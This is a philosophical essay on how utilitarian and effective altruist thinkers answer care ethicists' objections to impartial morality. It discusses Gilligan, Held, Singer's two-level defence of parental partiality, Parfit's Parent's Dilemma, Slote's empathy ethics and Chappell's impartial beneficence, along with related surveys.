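# How effective altruist and utilitarian philosophers defend impartiality against care ethics

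## What care ethicists object to in impartial morality

Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, counting everyone's wellbeing equally. Its best-known living defender, the philosopher Peter Singer, argued in 1972 that people in rich countries can prevent deaths from hunger and disease elsewhere by giving away part of their income, so they are always in some sense choosing who lives. His argument helped inspire effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and to act on the answer. Not all of them are utilitarians, but they commonly choose whom to help without regard to any tie they have to the recipient.

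Care ethics is a family of moral views that start from relationships, dependence and attention to particular people's needs. It grew out of feminist psychology and philosophy in the early 1980s. Its advocates object to impartiality, which means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. Utilitarians share a commitment to impartiality with many other modern moral philosophers. Partiality means giving extra weight to people one has a particular relationship with. A mother who spends her savings on her daughter's schooling, when the money would do more for a stranger's child, is being partial. Most people think she does nothing wrong. Many would add that she has a special obligation to her daughter, meaning a duty that arises from their relationship.

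Care ethicists have, in effect, spent forty years replying to an argument William Godwin made in 1793. In his example, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002), a rescuer at a fire can save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose writings will benefit thousands, or a chambermaid who is the rescuer's own mother. Godwin would save the archbishop. He asked what "magic" there was "in the pronoun 'my'" that could change the answer.

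### Kohlberg's scale and the "different voice"

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg followed boys and men over many years, asked them about hypothetical moral dilemmas, and sorted their answers into six stages of development. At Stage One, a person obeys to avoid punishment. At Stage Three, the good is whatever pleases or helps other people, and at Stage Six, the person judges by universal principles, independently of private needs and social convention. Women tended to score at Stage Three. Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who had worked with Kohlberg, blamed the scale. Her essay *In a Different Voice* (reprinted as Gilligan 1985) argued that a scale derived from male answers can only classify a different way of thinking as immature.

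Gilligan's main evidence came from interviews with twenty-nine women whom counselling services had referred to the study while they were deciding whether to end a pregnancy. She asked them about that decision and then gave them three of Kohlberg's dilemmas. In one, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal an overpriced drug that he cannot afford for his dying wife. On Kohlberg's scale, a high-scoring answer rests on the priority of life over property. One woman instead considered what the theft would do to Heinz, a man of small means who would probably go to prison, and called it "a supreme sacrifice". Across the interviews, Gilligan found an "injunction to care", a responsibility to notice and relieve trouble, whereas Kohlberg's men had spoken of respecting other people's rights.

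This is weak evidence about women and men. All twenty-nine women faced a single kind of decision, and the study had no men in a comparable position. Gilligan later denied that the two orientations line up strictly with gender. Carse (1991), in *The 'Voice of Care'*, sets the empirical question aside and agrees with the philosopher Marilyn Friedman that the "different voice" would matter to ethics even if there were no gender difference. That seems right, since the interviews show that a person can think hard about a moral problem without ranking principles, and that Kohlberg's scoring did not account well for such a person.

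Philosophers took up the idea quickly. Nel Noddings, in her book *Caring* (1984), analysed care as a relation between a "one-caring" and a "cared-for". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* explains that the one-caring becomes engrossed in the other person and receives them on their own terms, without projecting herself onto them, and that Noddings rejected universal principles as a guide to doing this. Sara Ruddick had already written about the kind of thinking that mothering requires. Held (2006), in *The Ethics of Care*, developed the approach into a moral theory that covers law, markets and international relations, and treated care as both a practice and a value. Michael Slote has since based a version of care ethics on empathy, and a 2023 volume edited by Carol Adams, Alice Crary and Lori Gruen directed related criticisms explicitly at effective altruism.

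### Three things impartiality can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on impartiality describes a professor who has five children and sits on a hiring committee. She is impartial among the job candidates if she chooses on merit. She is impartial among her children if she gives each of them equal care, regardless of merit. But she is partial to her own children over everybody else's, so the question of whether she is an impartial person has no answer. On the philosopher Bernard Gert's analysis, someone is impartial only in a certain respect and toward a certain group. She is impartial in this sense when what she does in that respect does not depend on which members of the group gain or lose.

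Impartiality can be a rule for officials, which forbids a judge, an umpire or a member of a hiring committee to favour friends. Hardly anyone objects to that. It can also be a method for everyday decisions, which would require the professor to give every child's interests equal weight whenever she decided how to spend an evening. Godwin reasoned this way about the fire. Brian Barry, a political philosopher who defended a more limited impartiality, complained that this method extends to all of life a standard that people ordinarily expect only of judges and bureaucrats.

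Impartiality can also be the final standard for justifying a practice. A person who counts every child equally might conclude that children do best when parents put their own first. A parent who accepts this reasoning could favor their own children in daily life and still have an impartial justification for doing so. Many utilitarians and most Kantians defend impartiality in this sense while allowing a good deal of partiality in daily life, so an objection only to impartiality as an everyday method of making decisions does not refute their view.

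Impartiality also differs from universalizability, the requirement that a moral judgment hold for anyone in the same position. On a minimal reading, universalizability requires people only to allow others the partiality they allow themselves. The professor meets this requirement if she agrees that other parents may put their children ahead of hers, even if she does not give all the children equal weight. A racist who sincerely thought everyone ought to accept his ranking of the races could also meet it.

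Held is also willing to give up universalizability, since she thinks a father can act rightly for his child without holding that every father ought to do the same. This claim is much more radical than denying that parents must weigh all children equally, and most of the care ethicists' case does not depend on it.

### Four objections

Care ethicists make several objections to impartial theories, often without distinguishing them. The objections rest on different premises, so a good reply to one may not answer another.

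One complaint is that impartial morality leaves out moral reasons that come from relationships. A parent has a reason to look after their child that an equally capable stranger lacks, even if the parent could do more good in some other way. A theory that recognises only the impartial value of outcomes cannot account for that reason. The argument supports basic partiality, the view that relationships give moral reasons in their own right, whether or not favouring close people has good overall effects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, someone can either give a friend a benefit or give a stranger a benefit one unit larger. If there are no further effects on anyone's character or friendships, a consequentialist (someone who judges acts solely by their outcomes, as utilitarians do) must favour the stranger, although common sense favours the friend.

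Held imagines an official who wants to reassign a mother's daughter to more favoured parents and demands to know why she cares about this child. The mother would more likely say "because she is my child" than that the girl has a conscious life, as all children do. Her answer is good evidence about what motivates parents. Whether it also justifies them is a separate question, which Held addresses with a harder example.

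Held describes a father who teaches at a school and has a special skill with troubled children. He calculates that he would do the most good by staying late there and leaving his own young child to his wife and others. Held stipulates that this holds even after he counts the good his attention would do the child, the pleasure it would give him, and the good the child might go on to do. She thinks he can still be right to go home. A utilitarian therefore can't answer her by saying that family life always does enough good to justify going home. But the example doesn't show that the father is right, because a utilitarian can accept the calculation and say that he should stay at school.

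Philosophers can press this objection without being care ethicists. Bernard Williams discussed a man who can save either his wife or a stranger, and thought that a husband who stops to ask whether impartial principles permit him to choose his wife has "one thought too many". Williams held that people's deepest projects and attachments give them their reason to go on living at all, and that morality cannot sensibly require them to be ready to give these up. Held welcomes his conclusion but objects that he still sets one individual's projects against universal rules, whereas she wants to talk about a relationship, which belongs to two people and does not reduce to the projects of either. Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, sorts the wider literature by whether philosophers ground partiality in projects, in relationships or in the individuals themselves, and one can hold any of these positions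 while rejecting the rest of care ethics.

A separate objection is that impartiality deprives people of knowledge they need to act well toward others. People learn what someone needs largely through attention, feeling and familiarity. A detached judge deliberately sets aside who the person is and how the two of them are related, and so knows less. Carse gives the example of a child crouched in a corner, who may want someone to come and touch her, to call to her, or to leave her alone. No principle of kindness settles which. Someone who has felt humiliation can often tell when a person is suffering it and when the others are only teasing. The political theorist Seyla Benhabib says that impartial reasoners see only a "generalized other", a bearer of the same rights as everyone else, and lose sight of the actual person. Carse concludes that the impartial observer is "disqualified rather than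 legitimated as a competent moral judge".

Carse considers the reply that impartiality governs how people justify their conduct and need not govern how they think from moment to moment. She answers that impartial principles may settle a teacher's general responsibilities to students but not what to do about one particular truant, so no single standpoint has final authority. Yet she also grants that impartial reasoning could itself endorse a requirement to attend closely to particular people. Utilitarians can accept this requirement, because they also want good information and can agree that a nurse who knows the patient sees more than a stranger following rules. The objection is therefore strong against impartiality as an everyday method but much weaker against it as a final standard. Held acknowledges that closeness can also mislead, because too much empathy may end in wrongful self-denial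 and benevolent concern may turn into control.

Held and others also object to the picture of human beings that they find behind impartial theories. Everyone starts life helpless, most people become dependent again in illness or old age, and some disabled people need care all their lives. No child chooses her parents. A morality designed for independent adults who make agreements as equals therefore assumes a condition that nobody is in throughout life, and Held says it treats people as if they were Robinson Crusoes. Eva Feder Kittay, a philosopher of disability and care, adds that this picture leaves out the people who do the unpaid work of looking after dependents.

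The force of this objection depends on the theory. David Gauthier tried to derive morality from a bargain among rational people with no concern for one another, and his system protects children and the severely disabled only to the extent that the bargainers happen to care about them. Utilitarians count a newborn's suffering directly, without any bargain, and Held credits them with recognising the importance of needs better than Kantians do. She still disagrees with how they add up the welfare of separate individuals, because she thinks trust between two people has a value that can't be divided into a benefit for each.

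Finally, care ethicists object that impartial theorists treat care as a mere means. Utilitarians usually do recommend that parents look after their own children, arguing that people do the most good for those they know and love. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on special obligations points out that this yields only a derivative obligation, which lapses whenever the parent could do more good elsewhere. Care ethicists think this account also gets the value of the relationship wrong. When Held's teacher compares his motives, he finds that he would stay late at school because universal rules recommend it, but would go home because he is his child's father. Held warns that relationships can decay into occasions for people "to reluctantly fulfill the duties imposed" on them. A daughter would have some reason to feel cheated if she learned that her father's attention would last only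 as long as it was the best use of his time.

This charge differs from the claim that relationships create basic reasons, and a theorist can answer the charge without accepting the claim. A consequentialist could value loving relationships as good in themselves, rather than as mere means, and still hold that a father should neglect his own child if that would keep two other families close. The father would then have the same reason to protect other families' relationships as to protect his own.

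### The room left for impartial justice

Care ethicists can consistently reject favouritism in courts and hiring committees. Noddings at first thought that care could replace justice, but Gilligan thought mature people would combine rights with responsibilities, and Held gives justice priority in law and care priority among family and friends. Held wants some justice at home too. A parent who persistently favours one of two children without a good reason, such as that child's greater need, is not caring for them well. Diemut Bubeck, whose work Held discusses, argues that fairness arises within the practice of care because carers have limited time and must decide among several people who need them.

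Held proposes that care forms the wider framework and justice has its place within it. She argues that without care no child would survive to have rights, whereas families have long provided care with very little justice. The point about survival shows that care has to come first in time, but it does not by itself show that care should prevail when the two conflict. Held separately claims that care is also the more inclusive value. She concedes to utilitarians that their way of thinking "can often best guide the policy choices of governments", though she does not trust it to uphold rights or to guide families and friends. She says that how care and justice should fit together "is a task still being worked on".

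## Whether impartial reasons can justify special care for one's own

Utilitarians have mostly answered care ethicists by agreeing that parents should put their own children first and giving impartial reasons for it. Kuhse, Singer and Rickard (1998) made this argument specifically in response to care ethics in *Reconciling Impartial Morality and a Feminist Ethic of Care*.

Samuelsson (2015), in *Partisk vs. opartisk moral* ("Partial versus impartial morality"), reconstructs Kuhse and colleagues' argument as a process of elimination. People reason morally in both partial and impartial ways, and the two outlooks often recommend opposite acts. One possibility is that both outlooks are genuinely moral and cannot be reconciled, a conclusion Kuhse and colleagues find too radical and disturbing. Another is that only one is genuinely moral, but then most people would have to give up a large share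 of their firmest moral beliefs. The remaining possibility is that both are genuine and only appear to conflict. In that case, they think, one outlook must justify the other, and impartial reasoning justifies partial habits better than partial reasoning justifies impartial ones.

They take their method of reconciling impartiality with special care from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, a person with all the facts and unlimited time reasons impartially and gets the right answer. Nobody can live at that level, because people are short of time and information and tend to reason with bias when they are personally involved. For everyday life they need habits and feelings that they can act on without much reflection, and they use critical thinking to judge which habits to have. On this view, a parent's habits may be thoroughly partial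 as long as the reasons for having them are impartial.

Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, gives impartial reasons for accepting special care for one's own. The more radical early Israeli kibbutzim raised children together in a children's house and frowned on parents who showed special affection for their own. Mothers crept in at night to kiss and hold their sleeping children. Singer infers that a campaign against parental love would produce a lot of guilt and coercion and very little impartiality. He adds that loving parents usually look after children better than paid staff can. Friendship and romantic love are even easier to defend, since few people live happily without them. The kibbutz story is a telling anecdote, but it concerns only the harm done by suppressing parental love. A care ethicist would say that the mothers had a good reason to go in, regardless of that harm.

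The same test limits partiality and rules out some loyalties altogether. Singer allows parents as much partiality as it takes to meet a child's needs and more important wants, and to make the child feel loved and protected, but not as much as it would take to satisfy the child's every desire. Many people once found it obvious that they owed more to members of their own race, just as they did with their families. Racial loyalty has done enormous harm and little good, and the desegregation of the American South showed that people can unlearn it. Singer therefore reverses Bernard Williams's phrase and says that philosophers who never examine their attachments have "one thought too few". A husband at his wife's bedside need not be thinking about impartial value, but at some point he ought to ask which of his loyalties he should keep.

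### What doctors and nurses chose

The 1998 argument rests partly on survey evidence about how people reason. A year earlier, Kuhse, Singer and colleagues (1997) had published their own survey, *Partial and impartial ethical reasoning in health care professionals*. They posted questionnaires to 1,000 Australian doctors and nurses, and 300 replied (178 doctors and 122 nurses). Each questionnaire described four dilemmas in which the respondent could help either their own mother or someone else of great merit. In one, the mother and a medical specialist who has devoted her career to disadvantaged communities fall from opposite sides of an ocean liner, and there is probably time to rescue only one. Respondents rated ten possible reasons, five partial and five impartial, and then said whom they should help.

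| The other person | Setting | What was at stake | Share choosing their mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge | Outside health care | Comfort | 41.5% |
| A medical specialist | Outside health care | Life | 89.8% |
| A saintly nun | Health care | Life | 80.6% |
| An accomplished sportswoman | Health care | Comfort | 15.0% |

Kuhse and colleagues had expected nurses, and respondents with a feminine gender identity, to favour their mothers more often. They found no link between the answers and sex, occupation or gender identity. They measured gender identity by asking people how well traits such as being "eager to soothe hurt feelings" described them. They suggest that most people have both outlooks, and that which one prevails depends on how much they personally stand to lose.

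This is weak evidence against one version of Gilligan's hypothesis, that women favour the people close to them more than men do. Seventy per cent of the people contacted did not reply, and those who did all worked in health care. The cases were also imaginary, and the researchers wondered whether that had weakened feelings of attachment, although they pointed out that this would not explain why the doctors were no more impartial than the nurses.

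The larger difficulty is that the questionnaire measured whom people would favour, whereas Gilligan was describing how they think. The woman she interviewed who worried about what prison would do to Heinz was not favouring anyone she knew. Kuhse and colleagues deliberately reduced care to partiality because they thought many of the other supposed contrasts disappear if traditional ethics is not equated with Kant's. That may be a sound philosophical reason, but it leaves the questionnaire a poor test of Gilligan's account. The sportswoman case is also hard to interpret, because a nurse who refuses to put her own mother first at work may simply be following the rule against favouritism on duty, which care ethicists also accept.

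The survey supports the modest claim that Kuhse and colleagues needed in 1998, that ordinary people use both outlooks. A questionnaire cannot settle whether one outlook justifies the other.

### Assigned duties and blameless wrongdoing

The two-level view explains why parents should have partial feelings, but not why a particular child has a claim on particular adults. The political philosopher Robert Goodin offered an explanation in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988). Everyone has a general duty to see that children receive care, but if everyone tried to perform it for every child, they would constantly interfere in one another's families. It works better to assign each child to someone, which makes a parent's special obligation her share of that general duty.

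Goodin reached this view by criticizing its rivals. One is that a relationship magnifies the duties people already have to everyone. If so, a government would have an especially strong duty not to harm its citizens, yet it may conscript them or dam their rivers, and it may not do either to foreigners abroad. Another is that fellow citizens belong to something like a mutual-benefit club. But such a club would have to give full membership to foreign workers who have contributed for years, and it would owe nothing special to citizens whose severe disabilities mean they will always take out more than they put in. Care ethicists make much the same complaint about theories that derive morality from a bargain.

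Goodin's model also covers cases where an assignment fails. *The Special Obligations Objection*, an article on the website utilitarianism.net, points out that when children lose their parents, flee their country or suffer abuse at home, the general duty falls back on everyone else. Someone who treats partiality as basic needs a separate duty to strangers to reach that result. More awkwardly, under Goodin's model Held's official, who wanted to move a girl to more favoured parents, could sensibly ask whether the assignment was the best one. A utilitarian would nearly always leave the girl where she was, because moving her would hurt her and frighten other families, but would give no further weight to the fact that her mother is her mother.

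Even a good assignment will sometimes conflict with the general good. Suppose a father can save either his own child or five other children. A utilitarian must say he ought to save the five. But the utilitarian also wants fathers to love their children fiercely, and a father who does will almost certainly save his own. Derek Parfit called this "blameless wrongdoing", acting wrongly from a motive it is good to have. Held's teacher, who goes home to his child, would be another example.

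The position is consistent, but critics can reject its assumption that the father needs excusing. Many people think he did what he ought to have done. The position also makes it harder to maintain that the two outlooks only appear to conflict, because when the father has to choose, the character that utilitarians want him to have inclines him against the act they want him to perform.

### Whether parental duties can lapse

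Samuelsson doubts that either the partial or the impartial outlook must be more basic and justify the other. Whatever makes moral judgments correct in general might make some partial and some impartial judgments correct, without either kind depending on the other for justification. People would test both kinds in the usual way, by asking whether a judgment is coherent, rests on full and accurate information, and fits the moral theory that best accounts for their considered intuitions. Samuelsson allows that a purely impartial theory might still prove best, but he objects that Kuhse and colleagues never argued that it does, because they compared impartial foundations only with partial ones.

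This seems correct as a criticism of the argument's structure. Utilitarians can reply that a single foundation is simpler, and that Samuelsson has not said which partial judgments would pass, though he does give a hint. Parents can universalize favouring their own children, but few people could universalize nepotism, because they would not accept losing out to it. A sincere racist can universalize too, so the requirement of accurate information would have to exclude him. In practice it often would, because racists have usually relied on false beliefs about other races.

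Samuelsson also worries that a derivative duty lapses when a parent could do more good another way. He believes he has duties to his children because of his relationship with them, and he cannot reconcile a duty that lapses in this way with what most people believe about parenthood.

The two-level view gives utilitarians a partial defence. On this view, people should keep a good habit even when they could put a particular evening to better use, and give it up only if some other general practice would do better. The experience of the kibbutzim suggests that such a practice would be hard to find. But *The Special Obligations Objection* grants that one can imagine situations in which people would do better to make themselves purely impartial, if they could do so without psychological damage. In those situations, the duty of special care would disappear. Samuelsson concedes that people ought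 perhaps to dismiss his contrary intuition, but says he would need a very convincing argument to do so.

Barry Maguire proposed that a consequentialist could protect the duty by counting the value of caring itself. He used a variation on Godwin's fire, in which Angela's generous mother and Becca's rather self-centred mother are trapped in a burning building. Becca holds the only oxygen mask, which she can use to save her own mother or give to Angela. Maguire argues that Becca's caring about her mother is good, and that its value strengthens Becca's reason to save her.

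Löschke (2017), in *The Value of Caring*, answers that Angela cares about her mother too. Suppose saving Angela's mother is worth 10, saving Becca's is worth 8, and each daughter's caring adds 5 to the value of saving her own mother. Becca must then compare 13 for her mother with 15 for Angela's, so saving Angela's mother still has more value. Maguire replies that only Becca can have Becca's attitudes. Löschke responds that only Becca can feel Becca's pain, yet everyone else still has a reason to relieve it. If Löschke is right, adding more impartial value won't give Becca a reason to save her mother on the grounds that she is her own mother. For that she needs an agent-relative reason, one that depends on who is acting, and basic partiality provides one.

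### Three arguments against basic partiality

Utilitarians can also criticize basic partiality. If it has serious faults of its own, they have less need to match every intuition that supports it.

Parfit's Parent's Dilemma is modelled on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people who each pursue their own aims both do worse than if they had cooperated. Ruth and Omar have one child each and cannot communicate. Each can either give their own child a small benefit, say 1 unit of wellbeing, or enable the other parent to give theirs a larger one, say 2 units.

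| | Omar helps his own child | Omar enables Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth helps her own child** | Ruth's child 1, Omar's child 1 | Ruth's child 3, Omar's child 0 |
| **Ruth enables Omar** | Ruth's child 0, Omar's child 3 | Ruth's child 2, Omar's child 2 |

Ruth and Omar can each give one unit of benefit to their own child or two units to the other's child. Whatever the other parent does, each parent's own child gets one unit more if that parent helps the child directly. But if both parents care only about their own child, each child ends up with 1 when both could have had 2. Parfit concluded that such a view is self-defeating, because when all parents successfully follow it, they achieve its aims less well than they could have. Utilitarians avoid this problem because they all share one aim.

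Parfit also described a repair that forbids partiality when everyone gains from cooperating and one expects enough others to cooperate. *The Special Obligations Objection* calls this ad hoc for anyone who thinks partiality is fundamental. A partialist can answer that Ruth has a partial reason to want such a rule, because it gets her child the larger benefit. She would still gain by breaking the rule while Omar kept it, so she also needs some concern for fairness. But Held and most other partialists already want some fairness in their theories.

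The dilemma also depends on how partial the parents are. With these numbers, Ruth will enable Omar to benefit his child unless she gives her own child at least twice the weight of his. For any fixed bias, the dilemma returns if the larger benefit is made only slightly better than the small one, but then less is lost when both parents favor their own children. Parfit's argument is a serious objection to the view that parents should care only about their own children, but hardly anyone holds that view.

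The charge of arbitrariness is aimed at moderate views, which give one's own child some priority but not unlimited priority. Almost everyone agrees that a parent may not save her child if a billion others would die as a result. So there must be some number of deaths at which saving the child becomes wrong, and *The Special Obligations Objection* asks what could be special about that number. According to the paper, the only positions that avoid this question are that one's own child always comes first or that every child counts equally. A utilitarian who approves of partial habits can at least say how to find the limit, by asking how much partiality would produce the most wellbeing.

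Partialists need not set a numerical limit on partiality in advance. In *On What Matters*, Parfit held that people have both partial and impartial reasons, and that which of them prevails depends on the case. The limit then falls wherever the reasons balance, as when someone weighs a promise against an injury. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, accept that such a view need not undermine morality, but they ask why the reasons should balance where they do. That is a fair question, and saying that the reasons balance doesn't answer it. However, the utilitarian's own answer is less precise than it sounds, because nobody knows how much parental partiality would maximize wellbeing.

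The third argument tries to discredit partial intuitions themselves. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick despaired of choosing between egoism and universal benevolence, the principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) argue that evolution gives us grounds to choose benevolence. Natural selection favours creatures that look after themselves and their kin, so it would have produced partial intuitions even if those intuitions were false. It would not have produced a belief in helping strangers at one's own expense, since acting on that belief usually reduces the number of one's descendants. They conclude that the belief in universal benevolence is more likely to come from reason.

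Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants all of this for the sake of argument, but argues that utilitarians would then lose a belief they need. Universal benevolence gives no guidance without some belief about what is good or bad for anyone, such as the belief that suffering is bad. Evolution explains that belief at least as easily as it explains parental love, because animals that are averse to injury tend to leave more descendants. So if an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad. Utilitarians may reply that suffering is plainly bad on reflection, whatever the origin of the belief, but parents may say the same about their duties to their children.

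De Lazari-Radek and Singer had anticipated part of this worry. They said that if evolution undermined every theory of wellbeing, no theory would be weakened relative to the others. Kahane compares this situation to that of cult members who discover that they think their leader is great only because they were brainwashed. They should not go back to arguing about what makes him great.

By 2016 Singer and de Lazari-Radek were calling their argument "persuasive but not decisive". They were replying partly to the philosopher Roger Crisp, who had pointed out that evolution also explains the human capacity for arithmetic without casting doubt on 7 + 5 = 12. They answered that bad arithmetic would have harmed our ancestors, whereas holding only true moral beliefs brings no evolutionary advantage. This is a good reply about arithmetic, but it also applies to the belief that suffering is bad, so it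 does not resolve Kahane's dilemma.

Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, has since moved closer to them about egoism. Preferring an outcome merely because one benefits from it oneself now seems to him less secure than preferring more value to less. He still thinks that special concern for one's kin can resist debunking. Sidgwick denied that it is self-evident that parents owe more to their own children, but Crisp suspects that the vast majority of rational people would reject that denial. He calls "incontrovertible" only the utilitarian principle that there is a reason to produce the greatest happiness when other things are equal, and he says that partiality to relatives or friends might outweigh this reason, so someone who thinks partiality is basic can agree with him on both points.

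Kahane's objection seems to defeat the evolutionary argument for utilitarianism. Singer's simpler point about race still holds, because the strength of a loyalty does not show that the loyalty is justified. That is a reason to examine partial intuitions, but it doesn't follow that they must pass an impartial test.

### Infinitely many people

*The Special Obligations Objection* ends by suggesting that people treat impartiality as the default in ethics and ask for a special justification of anything else. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026), published in the philosophy journal *Noûs*, casts doubt on that default. In the tradition of the economist John Harsanyi, it starts from what is good for each individual. It argues that if there are infinitely many people, a rational person who wants only what is best for each of them must care about some more than others. On this approach,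 the paper concludes, value is fundamentally agent-relative, so beneficence itself cannot give everyone the same impartial aim.

The result doesn't imply that a mother should put her daughter first, since caring about some people more than others need not mean caring most about one's family. A utilitarian can also reject the individualistic starting point, or doubt that anyone should revise everyday ethics because of infinite populations. But this argument rests only on rationality and a concern for what is best for each person, whereas the usual arguments for partiality rest on love and family, which utilitarians can try to explain away as bias.

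## Empathy, distant strangers and the limits of what effective altruism claims

Care ethicists and effective altruists also disagree about strangers. A woman who walks past a homeless shelter on her way to donate to a malaria charity isn't related to anyone that either one helps, yet many people would think better of her if she stopped at the shelter. Michael Slote defends that reaction on care-ethical grounds. In *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007) he bases all of morality on empathy. He distinguishes empathy, which is feeling another person's pain, from sympathy, which is feeling sorry for someone in pain. On his account an act is wrong if and only if it shows a lack of "fully developed empathic concern" for others. A father who refuses to help his daughter therefore acts wrongly even if he feels nothing for her.

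People empathize more strongly with a need they can see than with one they know only by description, and Slote does not regard this as a flaw. Suppose some miners are trapped underground, and rescuing them would use up the money for safety devices that would save more miners in later years. Slote says that most people feel they must rescue the trapped miners, and that someone who would rather buy the devices "shows a certain deficiency in empathy".

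Slote does allow that an empathic person may be moved to buy the devices if they would save enormously more people. In *A symposium on Michael Slote's The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (Slote, Noddings and colleagues, 2010), the philosopher John Cottingham objected that at that point Slote is simply counting lives, as a consequentialist would. Slote (2010), in *Reply to Noddings, Cottingham, Driver, and Baier*, answered that many people who think it wrong to kill one person to save five would allow it to save some vastly larger number, and that this does not make them consequentialists. That is a fair answer, since people can give weight to numbers and to other things as well. But Slote then has to say how many future miners would be enough, and he is no better placed to do so than a parent who admits that her child may not come before a billion others.

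### Chappell's case for overriding sympathy

In *Overriding Virtue*, Chappell (2019) defends impartial beneficence, the claim that reasons to help others favour doing the most good, whether the recipients are near or far. Non-utilitarians can accept this claim because it is compatible with believing in rights or special obligations.

Chappell first objects that human empathy might turn out to respond more readily to people of one's own race or sex. Slote had conceded that his ethics "may here be hostage to future biological and psychological research". Chappell thinks the mere possibility refutes Slote's theory. If natural empathy were racially biased, racism would still be wrong, and some other moral theory would have to explain why. That theory would presumably be true in the actual world as well, so it is hard to see why anyone would need Slote's.

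Slote has since told Chappell that he no longer thinks his view depends on such facts in this way. He gave a better defence in his 2010 reply, where he argued that biased empathy should be corrected with more empathy. Parents and teachers can make children more sensitive to people they will never meet. Slote expects the children to still prefer people they know, but to have substantial concern for everyone else.

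The difficulty for Slote is to explain why empathy counts as mature, or fully developed, when it has lost its racial bias but still favours people one can see. Cottingham asked why anyone ought to feel as much as a maximally empathic person does, and Slote replied that he could not make clear sense of the idea that such feelings "ought to be felt". He thinks empathy is already part of what moral words mean, so a person without it is like a blind person trying to understand claims about the colour red. This may explain why psychopaths fail to grasp morality, but it does not show which pattern of empathy is mature.

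Chappell then tries to settle the miners case without relying on feelings. He asks what self-interested people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know who they are or when they live. Suppose ten miners are trapped now and the devices would save twenty others later. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the thirty has a one-in-three chance of dying if the money is spent on the devices and a two-in-three chance if it is spent on the rescue, so she would choose the devices. Chappell calls it "a kind of moral fetishism" to put one's own sentiments above those additional lives.

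A care ethicist can refuse to go behind the veil because it hides who is in danger and how the chooser is related to them, and she thinks many moral reasons come from those facts. Benhabib's complaint about the "generalized other" applies directly to the veil. Chappell uses the veil to get an unbiased verdict, but the two sides disagree about whether responding to the person in front of you is a bias. The miners are still an awkward example for Slote. The men who will die later will also be trapped underground with people waiting for them, and a rescuer who could see them would feel for them just as strongly, so the men trapped now have priority only because their accident happened first.

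Someone who buys the safety devices may still seem cold, and Chappell takes this worry seriously. Bertrand Russell described an "abstract sympathy" that lets a person be moved by statistics, and Chappell thinks an ideally good person would feel distant needs as strongly as near ones. The rest of us can't, so we need a substitute, which he calls abstract benevolence. When someone else's need is more pressing, people with this disposition let general moral reasons override or redirect their inclination to help whoever is most noticeable.

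Overriding sympathy would feel quite different from redirecting it. If the woman on her way to donate had redirected her sympathy, she would pass the shelter untroubled. Chappell thinks that would show a mistake about what matters. Nobody should feel torn between two £20 notes, because either will buy the same things, but people are not interchangeable in this way, and a benefit to one does not make up for another's loss. So she is right to give the money where it will do the most good, but she should still feel the sympathy she overrides and find the choice uncomfortable.

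This is a good answer to the charge that impartial helpers must be callous. But it does nothing for the people in the shelter, and a care ethicist will say that care means responding to them. In her exchange with Slote, Noddings adds that caring requires some response from the person who receives it, and distant recipients often can't give one. She also observes that anyone who tries to care for all distant sufferers soon becomes helpless, because helping one more means neglecting the next. An effective altruist could accept the second point and conclude that one should choose very carefully whom to help. The missing response is more of a problem, since donors who never hear from recipients may not find out that they have misjudged what those people need unless a charity makes the effort to ask.

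### Leveling up

Chappell has also argued that impartiality need not mean caring less about one's family. He recommends leveling up by caring more about strangers, rather than leveling down to the same lukewarm concern for everyone, as people often imagine a utilitarian would. When you get to know someone, you usually come to care about her more and see more reasons to wish her well. Those reasons lie in what she is like, and she was like that before you met. So he thinks the best explanation of our indifference to strangers is that we can't see the reasons to care about them, not that there are none.

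The argument works well for friends, whom people choose partly for their qualities, but less well for children. Parents love a newborn before they know much about her, and the mother in Held's example explained her concern by saying that the girl was her child, not by describing what she had discovered in her. A shared history can also create new reasons, as when a friend has nursed you through an illness. And if closeness only revealed reasons that already existed, a father who came to know a neighbour's son as well as his own would have no reason to put his own son first, which few fathers would accept. Leveling up is a good argument for caring much more about strangers than most people do, but it doesn't show that relationships add no reasons of their own.

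Whether people extend more concern to strangers without withdrawing it from those close to them is an empirical question. *Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered online studies, with a total of 1,716 participants in the United States, that compared people's endorsement of impartial beneficence with their attitudes to relationships of varying closeness. One study covered how much care people ought to give, another how much blame they deserve for failing to give it, and the third how much guilt participants expressed over such failures. People who endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly showed greater and more even concern for others. They cared much more than average about socially distant people, without caring less about close ones. They were also more motivated to form communal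 relationships, though not to win general admiration.

Psychologists define impartial beneficence more strongly than Chappell does. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane et al., 2018) defines it as the view that we must give distant strangers as much moral weight as our closest relatives. Chappell's version leaves room for special obligations to relatives, so findings about people who hold the stronger view may not apply to people who hold only his.

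The results are also correlations. Believing in impartial beneficence may make people more caring, but caring people may also find the belief attractive, and some participants may give high answers to any question about care. Concern is also not scarce in the way that time and money are. A person can feel strongly for both her sister and a stranger, but she can't spend the same evening with each. Ragelis (2026), in *Impartial Beneficence Trade-Offs*, reports two large British studies in which impartially beneficent people were more willing to help a stranger instead of a friend when the stranger's need was greater, though they may care about their friends as much as anyone else does.

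Some evidence suggests that people close to impartial altruists do not mind their impartiality. *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* compares 59 altruistic kidney donors with 71 other people, and includes the closest friend or relative of each. The donors were more likely to divide resources evenly between close and distant people, but the researchers found no statistically significant link between impartiality and relationship quality. With so few participants, they could have missed a modest effect.

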